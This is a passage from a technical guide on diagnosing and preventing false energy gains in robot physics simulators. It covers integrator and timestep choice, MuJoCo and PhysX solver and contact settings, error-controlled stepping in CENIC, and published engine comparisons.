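| Bodies jitter and the solver reaches its limit | Early stopping or conflicting constraints | Add iterations: early stopping should improve, while a conflict may get worse |
| Energy rises at each bounce, whatever the timestep | Overlap correction during the bounce, or restitution with friction | Turn off overlap correction, then set restitution to zero |
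| A few returns are far above the rest | Launch, slow gain or a fault in the scoring | Replay the best episode with an energy balance |

### Testing with known faults

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael check simulations against formulas that a correct simulation must satisfy. Without motor torque, for example, Acrobot's energy should stay constant. Their method measures how far the simulated motion violates each formula. To test how reliable the method is, they put 15 deliberate faults into their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher, including wrong masses, missing terms in the equations of motion, coarse timesteps and scrambled observations.

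Without measurement noise, the method detected all 15 faults, identified the violated formula each time and raised no alarm on two correct versions. With a little noise, it found 12. A simpler test, which compared matched runs of the faulty and correct versions, still found all 15 with noise but couldn't identify what had broken.

The energy test failed on Acrobot at its standard timestep of 0.2 seconds because numerical drift hid even a 30% error in a link's mass or length. At 0.05 seconds, the test detected errors as small as 0.1%. A separate program searched recorded motion for a formula whose value stayed constant, without being given the formula for energy. It recovered the energy formula almost exactly at 0.01 seconds, but at 0.2 seconds it returned a formula that wasn't the energy.

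They also compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven environments and found no evidence of changed physics. But two releases with the same energy error, such as Acrobot's drift, would pass this comparison. The method also doesn't cover walking and running tasks with many contacts, where energy injections are a particular concern.

### What engine comparisons have found

Erez and colleagues, who develop MuJoCo, compared it with Bullet, Havok, ODE and PhysX at timesteps from 1/64 to 32 ms. MuJoCo stayed closest to its own short-timestep results, while PhysX and Havok deviated most from theirs. In the hardest test, a robot hand had to hold a capsule while the arm swung. The longest timestep at which the hand kept its grip was 16 ms in MuJoCo, 2 ms in PhysX, 1/4 ms in ODE and 1/32 ms in Bullet. Every engine could hold the capsule at a short enough timestep, so the failures came from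 numerical error.

Part of the gap may come from the motors. MuJoCo treated the fingers' damping implicitly, but the researchers added their own damping torques in Bullet and ODE. With the test's gains and damping computed from the velocity at the start of each step, a 10 g fingertip segment 2 cm long would become unstable at time steps above about 0.5 ms. In tests without contacts, RK4 conserved energy orders of magnitude better than Euler, but it lost this advantage once bodies touched.

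SimBenchmark also comes from the developers of RaiSim, one of the engines it compares. In its *ANYmal energy test*, a four-legged robot fell freely. MuJoCo with RK4 conserved energy best, and RaiSim did best among the engines that used a form of Euler's rule. The test may favour RaiSim's midpoint version of the rule, which is exact under constant gravity, as is Lynch's fix for the bouncing ball.

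ODE ranked first in SimBenchmark's *ANYmal momentum test* but was among the weaker engines on energy, so a good result on one conservation test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. In the *Bouncing test*, energy should have stayed constant because the collisions were elastic, but it rose slightly over time. SimBenchmark attributes the rise to errors in the contact impulses.

All these engines have changed since, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer simulators, Isaac Sim, Newton and Genesis, against motion-capture recordings of real objects. It used default settings and ran the rigid-body tests at 180 Hz. After 100 seconds, an undamped pendulum had lost 3.4% of its energy in Isaac Sim and 2.2% in Newton, but had gained 4.1% in Genesis.

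Even a current engine can therefore add energy to a simple pendulum. The Genesis pendulum also took about 2.5 times as long per swing as the real one, so the integrator may not be Genesis's only problem. Wang and colleagues used only one timestep size for this test, so it doesn't show how quickly the errors would shrink with smaller steps. Errors were larger in collisions. In a simulated row of hanging metal balls, the balls passed on only 20% as much momentum as the real ones in Isaac Sim, and 26% in Newton.

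### A humanoid that jumps on flat ground

*Physics causing jumps on humanoid robot on flat ground* shows how to diagnose a fault by elimination. A Unitree G1 jumps and slides, and the user needs only a ground plane and the supplied robot model to reproduce the problem.

No policy is running, so neither a learned exploit nor a badly chosen reward can have caused the energy gain. If the joint drives hold fixed targets, they can return only the energy their virtual springs stored at the start.

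The robot's feet might start below the ground. That could explain a jump at the beginning, but not, on its own, continued sliding. Starting the robot a centimetre higher would test this.

The user switched the solver to PGS but also turned off GPU dynamics, so the improvement that followed doesn't establish that the solver was at fault. Turning off GPU dynamics let some shapes pass through each other, and the robot may have settled because contacts were missing. A better test would change only the solver.

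An NVIDIA engineer tried the model and blamed the coupling between the joint drives, which by default had very high stiffness and no damping. The engineer suggested lower stiffness and some damping, and said a shorter timestep would make the simulation more accurate. The explanation is plausible, but a single stiff drive wouldn't create energy on its own, because an isolated undamped joint loses energy with PhysX's end-of-step drives. The error would have to arise when the solver handles several drives together, or drives and foot contacts together.

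Suspending the robot above the ground with the same drives would distinguish between these two possibilities. If it still shook, the drives alone would be enough to cause the problem. If it hung still, the foot contacts must be involved. One could then add damping and halve the timestep in separate runs. Nobody in the thread reported running any of these tests, and the forum team closed it before the user said whether the engineer's suggestions had worked. The stiff, undamped drives are therefore the most likely cause, but this remains unconfirmed.

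## Which timestep and integrator stop the gain, and at what cost?

A shorter timestep reduces most integration errors but can take an enormous amount of computing. Stanford's *CS225a Autumn 2014 Homework #1 Solution* (2014) measures energy drift in simulated robot arms under explicit Euler, with timesteps from 1 microsecond to 10 ms. For a four-hinge arm moving only under gravity, the error stayed well within 1% at 0.1 ms but far exceeded 1% within the first second at 10 ms. Even at 0.1 ms, which is 50 times shorter than the 5 ms common in legged-robot training, the four-hinge arm had a larger error than a three-hinge arm. Changing the integrator usually takes much less computing than shortening the timestep, so it makes sense to choose the integrator before the timestep.

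### Choosing the timestep

MuJoCo's developers call the timestep perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust, but they don't recommend a specific value because the workable range depends on the model. The stability limits from the earlier sections give a starting point for choosing one.

The timestep limit depends on the highest natural frequency in the model. For a single servo, this is √(k/I), where k is the stiffness and I is the least inertia the joint moves in any pose. When joints affect one another, the square of the highest frequency is the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹K, where M is the mass matrix and K is the stiffness matrix. Elastic tendons and contact springs can also set the highest frequency. Training programs often vary masses and gains at random to prepare a policy for the real robot, so the lightest and stiffest variant sets the limit. With 20% less inertia and 20%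 more stiffness, the frequency rises by 22%.

Then apply the stability limit with a margin, because a simulation just inside the limit is stable but inaccurate. For an undamped spring released from rest under semi-implicit Euler, the limit is hω = 2, and the errors below it are:

| hω | Timesteps per oscillation | Range of computed energy (true value = 1) | Oscillates too fast by |
|---|---|---|---|
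| 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.51 to 20 | 32% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.67 to 2 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 0.80 to 1.33 | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 31 | 0.91 to 1.11 | 0.2% |

A quarter of the stability limit, or hω = 0.5 without damping, is a reasonable first choice of timestep. The forearm from the section on stiff motors has a natural frequency of 100 rad/s and critical damping. If the program computes the damping from the velocity at the start of the step, the limit is 8.3 ms, and a quarter of that is about 2 ms. If it uses the velocity at the end of the step, damping no longer lowers the limit, so the timestep can be a quarter of the undamped 20 ms limit, or 5 ms. Both timesteps divide a 20 ms control step evenly.

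The last stage is to halve the timestep until the results stop changing. With a 5 ms timestep and end-of-step damping, the forearm's oscillation shrinks to 71% of its size every 5 ms. The real joint's error would eventually shrink faster, to 61% every 5 ms. The simulated figure falls to 67% with a 2.5 ms timestep and 64% with 1.25 ms. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the task, so the quantity to watch is the one that earns the reward, such as walking speed or jump height.

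Suppose a trained policy walks at 2.00 m/s with 5 ms timesteps, 1.62 m/s with 2.5 ms and 1.60 m/s with 1.25 ms, averaged over enough episodes that each comparison has a standard error of 0.03 m/s. The first drop is much larger than the standard error, but the second is within it, so 2.5 ms is short enough for this policy. A new policy trained at 2.5 ms may learn faster or more abrupt movements that need a shorter timestep, so the test needs repeating after training.

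This check takes little computing. Running a hundred 20-second episodes at a 1.25 ms timestep takes 1.6 million steps, while the legged-robot training run described at the start took nearly 8 billion. If halving the timestep makes a launch worse, the cause is probably overlap correction, and shortening the timestep further won't help.

### The effective inertia M + hD + h²K

An end-of-step integrator has to find a velocity that depends on forces that depend on that same velocity. For one servo with position error e, using the end-of-step state for both the spring and the damper gives

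I(v′ − v) = −h[k(e + hv′) + dv′]

Collecting the terms that contain the new velocity v′ gives

(I + hd + h²k)v′ = Iv − hke

The expression in brackets acts as the joint's inertia during the step. For a whole robot it becomes the matrix M + hD + h²K. M is the real inertia. The term hD comes from the damper, which applies a torque dv′ against the new velocity for a time h. The term h²K comes from the spring, whose torque changes by khv′ as the joint moves by hv′, and that extra torque also acts for a time h.

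At 10 ms, the two added terms make the forearm's effective inertia four times its real inertia, but at 1 ms they add only 21%. Starting at rest with an error of 0.01 rad, the forearm does the following in its first 10 ms:

| Forces evaluated at the end of the step | Effective inertia (kg m²) | New velocity (rad/s) | Remaining error (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Damping | 0.03 | −0.33 | 0.0067 |
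| Damping and stiffness | 0.04 | −0.25 | 0.0075 |
| Exact motion | | −0.37 | 0.0074 |

With no end-of-step forces, the forearm reaches its target moving far too fast, which starts the growing oscillation described earlier. Adding the stiffness term brings the position very close to the exact value, but the velocity is then about a third too low.

### MuJoCo's five integrators

MuJoCo's integrators differ mainly in which forces they include in D and K.

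`Euler` covers only joint damping, while `implicitfast` also covers motor damping and fluid drag. `implicitfast` leaves out the Coriolis and centrifugal terms of jointed bodies because their derivatives take the most computing and make the matrix asymmetric, which rules out a faster way of solving the equations. `implicit` includes those terms and uses the slower method. Neither `implicitfast` nor `implicit` covers damping in a tendon that connects separate branches of the robot.

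The fourth integrator, `discrete`, was added in September 2026. It is the only one that covers stiffness, so springs and position servos stay stable at timesteps far larger than 2/ω_max. It also solves for contact forces and the new velocity together.

In the older integrators, the constraint solver and the velocity update are separate stages that use different inertias. The solver chooses a contact force that would produce the right acceleration for an inertia of M, but the integrator then updates the velocity using M + hD. For the forearm at 10 ms, M + hD is three times M, so the arm gets only a third of the intended change in velocity. If the solver chose a force to stop the arm within one step, the arm would keep two thirds of its speed and move further into the obstacle. MuJoCo's soft contacts normally spread the stop over several steps, but the arm still gets only a third of the intended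 change in each step. `discrete` uses one effective inertia for both, so its developers recommend it when stiff servos, springs or strong damping interact with contacts.

`discrete` is still under active development. With the PGS solver, it leaves the stiffness and damping of motors and tendons out of the effective inertia, so a position servo has its old stability limit again. It also leaves out Coriolis and centrifugal terms, and MuJoCo's developers recommend `implicit` for mechanisms in which those forces dominate. The acceleration it reports is the change in velocity divided by h, so the same state gives different readings at different timesteps, which changes the input to a policy that uses a simulated accelerometer.

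The fifth integrator, `RK4`, uses no end-of-step forces.

The complicated pendulum that diverges with `Euler` also diverges quickly with `implicitfast`, because omitting the Coriolis and centrifugal terms makes the simulation unstable. The documentation gives no result for `discrete`, which omits the same terms.

MuJoCo's changelog gives timings from March 2023 for a very large model with 627 degrees of freedom, on one core of an AMD 3995WX processor:

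| Integrator | Evaluated at the end of the step | Pendulum example | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Euler` | joint damping | diverges | 0.50 ms |
| `implicitfast` | joint, motor and fluid damping | diverges | 0.53 ms |
| `implicit` | the same, plus Coriolis and centrifugal forces | loses energy | 0.77 ms |
| `discrete` | damping, stiffness and contacts | no published result | no published timing |
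| `RK4` | none | conserves energy well | about 2 ms, estimated from its four evaluations |

Before that release, `implicit` took 5 ms per step, so advice to avoid it because it is slow may be out of date. `implicitfast` takes 6% longer per step than `Euler`, but it can save more time than that by allowing a longer timestep. If a motor's damping limits `Euler` to a 2 ms timestep, as with the forearm, one simulated second of the large model takes 250 ms of computing, compared with 106 ms for `implicitfast` at 5 ms. The ratios may differ for a single legged robot, which has far fewer joints than this model, and on graphics processors, which work differently.

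MuJoCo's developers recommend `implicitfast` for most models and `Euler` only for compatibility with older ones. `RK4` is useful mainly for nearly frictionless mechanisms without contacts.

### What Newton, PhysX and Drake use

MuJoCo's developers wrote in 2023 that `implicitfast`, the recommended integrator, would become the default in a future version, but Newton's 2026 documentation page *MuJoCo Integration* still lists `Euler` as MuJoCo's default. A model file that names no integrator therefore runs with `Euler`, which computes motor damping from the velocity at the start of each step.

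Newton's MuJoCo solver runs on MuJoCo Warp, the GPU version of MuJoCo that MuJoCo's developers officially released in February 2026. Newton's developers changed the solver's default integrator to `implicitfast` for better stability on stiff systems. Newton reads the integrator setting only when it constructs the solver. Changing it in the model afterwards has no effect, so a user trying to compare two integrators could unknowingly run the same one twice.

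According to Kurtz and Castro, Isaac Sim and Drake also advance in fixed timesteps. Isaac Sim uses PhysX, whose end-of-step joint drives treat a servo more as `discrete` does than as `implicitfast` does. Drake's fixed-step mode combines compliant contacts with a convex solver.

### Letting the error set the timestep

A fixed timestep has to be short enough for the most violent moment of a simulation, even if that moment lasts a few milliseconds. Engineering software for cars and aircraft often uses error-controlled integration instead, which adjusts the timestep to meet a tolerance set by the user. Stiff contacts usually make this method very slow, a problem Kurtz and Castro designed CENIC to avoid.

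CENIC computes each step twice. It takes one full step of length h and, from the same starting state, two steps of length h/2. The difference between the two final positions is an estimate of the error, e. If e is within the tolerance ε, CENIC accepts the result of the two half steps. Otherwise it discards the attempt and tries again with a shorter step. The formula for the new length is

h_new = 0.9h√(ε/e)

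The square root appears because the estimated error grows with h², and the factor of 0.9 leaves a small margin. After an accepted step, the same formula can make the next one up to five times as long.

Away from contacts, CENIC's basic step is semi-implicit Euler, so for a falling ball, the positions after one full step of length h and after two half steps differ by gh²/4. If the first attempt is 0.1 s, the difference is 2.5 cm. With a tolerance of 1 mm, CENIC rejects that step and tries 18 ms, which reduces the difference to 0.8 mm. It shortens the step again when the ball reaches the floor.

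Kurtz and Castro tested CENIC by replaying a recording of a real robot that dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin and then emptied the bin onto a wire dish rack. Thin objects can pass through each other or rattle when the timestep is too long. The speeds below are relative to real time, so 200% means twice as fast:

| Setting | Speed | Visible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 20 ms | 102% | yes |
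| Fixed, 10 ms | 180% | yes |
| Fixed, 2 ms | 43% | yes |
| Fixed, 1 ms | 21% | no |
| Tolerance 10⁻¹ | 218% | yes |
| Tolerance 10⁻² | 463% | yes |
| Tolerance 10⁻³ | 342% | no |
| Tolerance 10⁻⁴ | 132% | no |

Among the runs without visible errors, the fastest error-controlled run was 16 times as fast as the fixed-step run. It could take long steps while the robot moved slowly and short ones when the objects hit the rack.

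CENIC's advantage is smaller or absent when collisions never stop. In a scene where 20 hard spheres and cubes fell into a bin, CENIC with a tolerance of 10⁻³ took about half as many steps as a fixed 10 ms timestep, but needed 0.61 seconds of computing instead of 0.26. Each CENIC step requires three contact solves instead of one. The comparison doesn't show whether the fixed-step run was accurate enough.

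Error control also works poorly with an unsuitable integrator. In another test, a gripper holding a peg by friction fell and hit the ground. With the same tolerance of 10⁻³, a third-order Runge-Kutta method produced noisy contact forces, while CENIC's stayed smooth. With Runge-Kutta, the positions looked right at first, but the gripper later dropped the peg.

The speed comparison with other engines is less informative because the engines used different contact stiffnesses. CENIC took about as long as MuJoCo, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Drake to simulate a four-legged Spot robot dropped on the ground. At a fixed 1 ms timestep, Spot sank up to 3.1 cm into the ground in MuJoCo and 6.4 mm in CENIC. Kurtz and Castro stress that this test measures only speed.

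### A position tolerance is not an energy tolerance

CENIC checks for error by comparing two estimates of position, ignoring velocity. Velocity changes so abruptly at an impact that including it would require many tiny steps, and leaving it out made contact-heavy simulations more than ten times faster. But the check can then miss false energy. With a 1 ms step, two estimates of a ball's rebound speed can differ by about 1 m/s while the estimated positions agree to within 1 mm. Both estimates in the next step start from the accepted velocity, so the program doesn't detect the earlier difference.

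In the published energy test, Kurtz and Castro dropped a ball onto a floor with no contact damping and measured how much energy it had lost after ten seconds and 11 bounces. With the half-step method, the loss shrank in proportion to the timestep. With a second-order version of CENIC, it shrank in proportion to the square of the timestep, but this version was less stable and took 5 to 20 times as long on the scene with hard objects. They chose the half-step method, partly because they consider strict energy conservation rarely critical in robotics.

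The tolerance also applies to each step separately, so small errors can still add up over an episode, and a CENIC user still needs to check the energy balance. But CENIC removes one weakness that evolved robots have exploited. Cheney and colleagues' soft robots got a longer timestep by having few cells. CENIC would have shortened the step when the computed positions disagreed.

### Variable timesteps in parallel training

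Kurtz and Castro ran all their tests on a single processor thread. Reinforcement learning typically simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. This is fastest when every robot does the same calculation at the same time, a pattern that variable timesteps disturb.

Suppose 4,096 robots train with a 20 ms control step. At any moment, 99% of them need two timesteps of 10 ms, while 1% are in a hard collision and need 20 timesteps of 1 ms. The average robot needs 2.2 timesteps per control step, but the chance that no robot is in a hard collision is 0.99⁴⁰⁹⁶, which is practically zero. If the policy has to wait for all the robots before it chooses the next actions, every control step takes as long as 20 timesteps, and about 89% of the processor's capacity is idle.

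The batch then takes as many timesteps as it would with a fixed timestep of 1 ms, and the error estimate requires three contact solves per timestep instead of one. Compared with a fixed timestep of 5 ms, that is five times as many timesteps and 15 times as many solves. A program could cap the number of timesteps per control step, but it would lose the accuracy guarantee in the collisions where accuracy matters most. It could also let robots that finish early continue without waiting for the others, but this would complicate the training program.

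Kurtz and Castro expect parallel hardware to help and point to recent work that combined error-controlled integrators with MJX. They leave tests of policy learning to future work. For now, CENIC is probably more useful for checking policies trained with a fixed timestep than for training new ones.

### False damping

Evaluating a spring's torque at the end of the timestep prevents the spring from gaining energy, but also makes it lose energy that a real spring would keep. The end-of-step torque contains an extra term, −hkv′, where h is the timestep, k is the stiffness and v′ is the velocity at the end of the step. This term has the same form as damping, with a coefficient of about hk. As a fraction of critical damping, that is hω/2, where ω is the natural frequency.

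The loss depends strongly on frequency. This is how much energy an undamped spring has left after one simulated second if the integrator evaluates its force at the end of each step:

| Natural frequency | 5 ms timestep | 1 ms timestep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 95% | 99% |
| 2 Hz | 45% | 85% |
| 5 Hz | 0.8% | 37% |
| 10 Hz | practically none | 2% |

In MuJoCo, springs and position servos lose energy this way under `discrete`, but not under `implicitfast`, which leaves stiffness out of the end-of-step forces. A limb swinging under gravity doesn't lose energy this way under either integrator, because gravity isn't part of K. Its Coriolis and centrifugal forces can still cause losses under `implicit`, as in the pendulum example.

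False damping changes what a hopping robot's policy has to learn. Suppose a robot lands with 10 J on a leg spring with a natural frequency of 2 Hz. The spring should return all 10 J as it compresses and extends, but with `discrete` at 5 ms it returns 8.2 J. To keep hopping to the same height, the policy has to learn to add 1.8 J with the robot's motors on every hop. On the real robot, where the spring doesn't lose that energy, the same motor commands would make each hop higher than the last until the policy's feedback reduced the motor effort.

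Simulated servos can mislead in the opposite way, by making weak damping look sufficient. For example, if a servo has a natural frequency of 100 rad/s and only 10% of critical damping, each swing of the real joint past the target is 73% as large as the one before. In a simulation with end-of-step forces and a 5 ms timestep, each is only 34% as large. An engineer may therefore consider the damping adequate, and a policy may learn abrupt movements that would make the real joint oscillate.

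Stanford's course solution makes the same argument in general terms. A controller tuned in a simulator with too much damping may overshoot or become unstable on the robot, while one tuned with too little may be too weak to reach its targets. These are reasoned predictions, not results from a real robot.

### When a loss is acceptable

For most walking and grasping tasks, a small numerical loss of energy is safer than a small gain. A gain can grow without limit, throw the robot into the air, or give a policy energy to exploit. Real gearboxes also lose energy, and engineers often know only roughly how much, so a numerical loss much smaller than the real one may make little difference.

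An engineer can also compensate for false damping in a lightly damped spring by lowering the damping set in the model. If a real leg spring has 10% of critical damping and the integrator adds 3%, the engineer should set 7%. This works only if the real damping is larger than the false damping. Otherwise the engineer needs a shorter timestep or an integrator that doesn't damp the spring.

The correction is valid for only one timestep. Because the false damping is proportional to h, changing the timestep from 5 to 2 ms changes the simulated robot. A policy trained at 5 ms may therefore perform worse at 2 ms even if it never exploited an energy gain, which can make the halving test described above misleading. An energy balance of both runs would show whether the shorter timestep removed a false gain or a false loss.

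Numerical energy loss is a bigger problem when the task depends on stored energy, as in hopping on springs, swinging from bar to bar or tumbling through the air. The policy has to learn when to add energy and how much, and false damping distorts both. The damping can also hide a false energy gain elsewhere, such as one from a contact error that the policy has learned to trigger.

An engineer who has the hardware can easily check the damping by switching off the motors, pulling the real leg back against its spring, releasing it and recording how quickly the swings die out. If the simulated leg stops much sooner than the real one at the chosen timestep, and halving the timestep makes it swing for longer, the integrator causes at least part of the difference.

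## Which solver, contact and motor settings stop bodies from being launched?

A better integrator can't lift a foot out of the ground or settle a conflict between a motor and a contact. Those faults have their own settings, and nearly every one of them distorts something in return. Many models never override the defaults, which MuJoCo, NVIDIA and Isaac Lab document as follows:

| Setting | Default | Documented for |
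|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo timestep | 2 ms | MuJoCo 3.11.0, July 2026 |
| MuJoCo constraint solver | Newton, at most 100 iterations, tolerance 10⁻⁸ | MuJoCo 3.11.0, July 2026 |
| MuJoCo contact margin and gap | both 0 | MuJoCo 3.9.0, May 2026 |
| MuJoCo contact response (`solref`) | time constant 20 ms, damping ratio 1 | MuJoCo 3.3.0, 2025 |
| PhysX update rate in NVIDIA's Omniverse | 60 Hz | Omni Physics 109.0 |
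| PhysX solver in Isaac Lab | temporal Gauss-Seidel (TGS) | Isaac Lab 3, 2026 |
| PhysX iterations | 4 position, 1 velocity | PhysX manual |

Numbers in configuration examples are not defaults, and copying them can cause problems. Isaac Lab's example for contact-rich manipulation turns on an extra stabilisation pass at 120 Hz, although the same page recommends that pass only below 30 Hz. The pass also corrupts contact sensors' force readings, which matters if the policy uses them.

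### Overlaps

PhysX lets users cap the speed at which the solver pushes overlapping bodies apart. This cap, the maximum depenetration velocity, limits the energy that the correction can add, but it doesn't prevent the overlap. *Simulation Tuning*, a guide to the old Isaac Gym, gives the default as 100 m/s in one place and 5 m/s in another. A body that leaves the ground at 100 m/s could rise 510 m, so a cap that high is no use against launches. At 5 m/s, the body could still rise 1.3 m.

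Neither number is a safe guess for a current release. NVIDIA's stability guide and Isaac Lab's page on PhysX settings give no default for the cap, so users should set it explicitly on every body. If β = 0.2, one step's overlap adds at most a fifth of the landing speed, so a cap of 1 m/s, as in the earlier examples, does not affect ordinary landings at up to 5 m/s.

A low cap on depenetration velocity makes bodies separate slowly. With a cap of 1 m/s, a foot that has penetrated 5 cm needs at least 50 ms to come out. Unity's *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity* warns that very small values may fail to separate bodies, and *Simulation Tuning* suggests a high cap where large forces keep pressing bodies together.

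Contact offsets can prevent the overlap by letting the engine create a contact while two shapes are still slightly apart. The solver then lets them approach only until their surfaces touch. For example, a foot that is 1 cm above the ground and moving down at 5 m/s would end a 5 ms timestep 1.5 cm deep without an early contact. With one, the solver slows the foot to 2 m/s, so it moves exactly 1 cm and touches the ground. *Integration parameters*, from the documentation for Rapier, another physics engine, gives the same reason for creating contacts early.

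In PhysX, two shapes form a contact when the distance between them falls below the sum of their contact offsets, and they come to rest at the sum of their rest offsets. The Isaac Gym guide lists defaults of 2 cm and 1 cm, so contacts would begin at 4 cm and the shapes would rest 2 cm apart. The solver then has 2 cm to stop them, which is enough for approach speeds up to 4 m/s at a 5 ms timestep but only 1.2 m/s at 60 Hz. Setting the rest offsets to zero doubles the stopping distance and keeps feet from hovering. If the rest offsets sum to a negative number, the shapes rest inside each other, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*.

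Larger contact offsets produce more contacts, which can overflow the fixed-size buffers PhysX uses to store contacts on a graphics processor. According to Isaac Lab, a buffer that is too small can crash the run or silently drop contacts. If a foot's contact is dropped, the foot sinks and may be deep in the floor before the solver registers contact again. Isaac Lab's guidance is to treat every buffer warning as a failure.

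MuJoCo's equivalent settings, margin and gap, changed meaning in version 3.9.0. According to MuJoCo, contact forces used to begin at a distance of margin minus gap, and they now begin at the margin. In an unchanged model with both values at 10 cm, the floor used to push on a body only once they touched, but it now pushes from 10 cm away. A robot placed with its feet on the ground therefore starts as if it had sunk 10 cm into the floor. Setting the new margin to the old margin minus the old gap restores the previous behaviour.

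Raising the starting pose fixes robots that start underground. A 12 kg robot dropped from 2 cm hits the ground with 2.4 J, a tenth of the energy added by the 5 cm overlap in the earlier reset example. On uneven ground, the program has to check the terrain under each foot. Because the robot starts every attempt with a short fall, the policy's first few observations show it landing instead of standing.

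Links that overlap need a collision filter unless one is the other's parent, because PhysX never checks for collisions between a parent and its child. NVIDIA recommends first turning off all self-collision as a test and, if that helps, filtering only the pair that causes the problem. According to NVIDIA's *Release notes*, the Gain Tuner in Isaac Sim can now turn off self-collision for one run without changing the robot file.

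Each filter also removes a real obstacle, so a policy may learn to swing one link through another. Removing collision shapes to save computation has the same effect. Isaac Lab's model of ANYmal-C, a four-legged robot, keeps collision shapes on the knees and feet but not on the rest of the legs, according to Isaac Lab's *PhysX Simulation Performance and Tuning*. A shin in that model can pass through the edge of a step.

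### MuJoCo's contact spring and its guard

MuJoCo controls the separating speed through `solref`, which describes the contact as a spring and damper. MuJoCo's *Modeling* defines its two numbers as a time constant T and a damping ratio, where 1 means critical damping. If a body starts at rest at depth p, its depth after time t is roughly

p(1 + t/T)e^(−t/T)

The upward speed peaks at 0.37p/T. After that, the formula gives a force that pulls the body back down, but a contact can only push, so only gravity slows the body. With the default T of 20 ms, a body 5 cm deep reaches 0.9 m/s and barely clears the floor. The robot that started 10 cm deep after the margin change would reach 1.8 m/s.

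Unlike the speed from Baumgarte correction, this speed doesn't grow when the timestep shrinks. Doubling T halves the speed and cuts the energy to a quarter, but it makes the ground softer. For a damping ratio of 1, MuJoCo gives the depth at which a body rests as

r = a(1 − d)T²

where a is the acceleration the body would have without the contact, and d, the impedance, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the contact resists. With d = 0.95, a body under gravity rests 0.2 mm deep at T = 20 ms, 0.8 mm at 40 ms and 5 mm at 100 ms. Softer contacts also last longer, which changes how a foot pushes off.

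Making T very short causes the opposite problem, because the contact becomes too stiff for the timestep. A critically damped contact diverges when T is below about 1.2h, according to the forearm's stability formula. MuJoCo's `refsafe` guard, which is on by default, therefore raises any time constant below 2h to 2h. MuJoCo's documentation describes this rule only for the time constant, so the guard may not protect a model that specifies stiffness and damping directly.

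The guard can also make the test at half the timestep misleading. Suppose a model sets T to 5 ms. At a 5 ms timestep the guard raises T to 10 ms, but at 2.5 ms it leaves T at 5 ms. The contact in the second run is therefore four times as stiff and pushes bodies out of an overlap twice as fast, so the two runs differ even if neither has an integration error. Under the new `discrete` integrator, the guard acts only when T times the damping ratio is below h, according to MuJoCo. It then uses the stiffest spring that won't rebound at that timestep.

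### Poor convergence

The simplest remedy for a solver that stops too early is to increase the number of position iterations. In PhysX, each robot or object has its own iteration count, which the scene limits to a range. If the scene's maximum is 4, raising a robot's count to 16 has no effect, and the user may wrongly conclude that early stopping isn't the problem. NVIDIA's *Simulation Performance Guide* shows how to force a count by setting the scene's minimum and maximum to the same value. NVIDIA advises against trusting the remaining error that PhysX reports, so measuring overlaps and gaps in the joints is better.

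Whether it is better to add substeps or iterations depends on the solver. According to NVIDIA, projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS) is typically faster per iteration, while temporal Gauss-Seidel (TGS) is often stable with fewer iterations. With PGS, extra substeps improve the simulation far more than extra iterations but take much more computation, according to *Simulation Tuning*. With TGS, the two have more similar effects, so extra iterations are usually the better choice because they take less computation.

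According to Isaac Lab, PGS tolerates stiff older models better. But NVIDIA has received reports that effective joint friction differs between the two solvers, so a policy trained with one may walk differently with the other.

#### Velocity iterations

Velocity iterations remove some of the speed that overlap correction added. However, *Simulation Tuning* warns that they can harm convergence and make the simulation less stiff, and it suggests using zero velocity iterations with the TGS solver.

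Velocity iterations can both slow the correction of overlap and prevent a launch, as the 10 kg block on the 1 kg block shows. Suppose the two have sunk too deep and are rising together when the position iterations end. Their speed carries into the next timestep, where it helps the solver raise them further. As in the earlier example, each velocity iteration removes only 1/11 of their speed, but four remove 32%, so the blocks stay deep for longer. If the heavy block is gone, a single velocity iteration removes all of the light block's speed and prevents the launch.

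NVIDIA also recommends zero velocity iterations with TGS for drives on its general-purpose joints. Before release 105.1, PhysX converted velocity iterations beyond the fourth into position iterations without a warning. Older robot files need checking because they may now behave differently.

#### Outside forces on every iteration

By default, PhysX applies gravity and other external forces only at the start of a timestep, not in each of TGS's short intervals. This can make the engine report a velocity for a body that has no net motion. Suppose a motor holds a sliding joint against gravity and the timestep has two intervals. The joint can sink in the first and rise at the same speed in the second. It ends every timestep in the same position, but the engine reports the upward speed from the second interval. At 60 Hz, that false speed can reach 0.04 m/s.

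An option called `enable_external_forces_every_iteration` spreads the forces over the intervals. Isaac Lab added it on 15 December 2025, in version 0.50.4 of the core package, along with a warning for anyone who uses TGS without it, according to the *Extensions Changelog*. NVIDIA recommends the option when a joint has settled but still reports a velocity. Otherwise, an energy balance or a reward based on joint or body velocity would count that false velocity as real. The option takes extra computation and has no effect with PGS.

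#### Contacts last

PhysX normally handles contacts with movable objects early in each sweep, so stiff motors and joints can override them and leave a gripper's fingers sunk in the object. The option `solve_articulation_contact_last` moves these contacts towards the end of the sweep and enforces joint-speed limits after them. Isaac Lab added the option in October 2025, and it requires Isaac Sim 5.1 or later.

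According to NVIDIA, the new order can reduce lasting overlap and strengthen the grip. Part of that strength is a side effect of the order, because the contacts have to resist joint speeds that the limit hasn't yet reduced, which raises the contact and friction forces. A policy may then learn to lift objects with less effort than a real gripper needs. The option also slows the simulation, though less than a shorter timestep would.

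#### Iterations and tolerance in MuJoCo

MuJoCo's default Newton solver usually converges in two or three iterations, according to the MuJoCo documentation, so it rarely reaches the default limit of 100. Training programs often set a much lower limit, and the result can then depend on the solver's starting guess, which is least accurate just after a reset. Running a few test episodes with the limit back at 100 shows whether the lower limit affects the results.

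The tolerance needs more care with PGS, because MuJoCo compares it with the improvement made by the last sweep. If PGS is converging very slowly, it can stop while still far from the solution. Setting the tolerance to zero makes PGS run to the iteration limit.

Iteration counts chosen for older versions of MuJoCo may not suit newer ones. According to MuJoCo, version 3.11.0 needs roughly half as many PGS iterations as before. Version 3.7.0 added a missing acceleration term to the constraints that close loops, which made four-bar linkages much more stable. For a robot with closed loops, upgrading may therefore help more than adding iterations.

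### Motors that fight the solver

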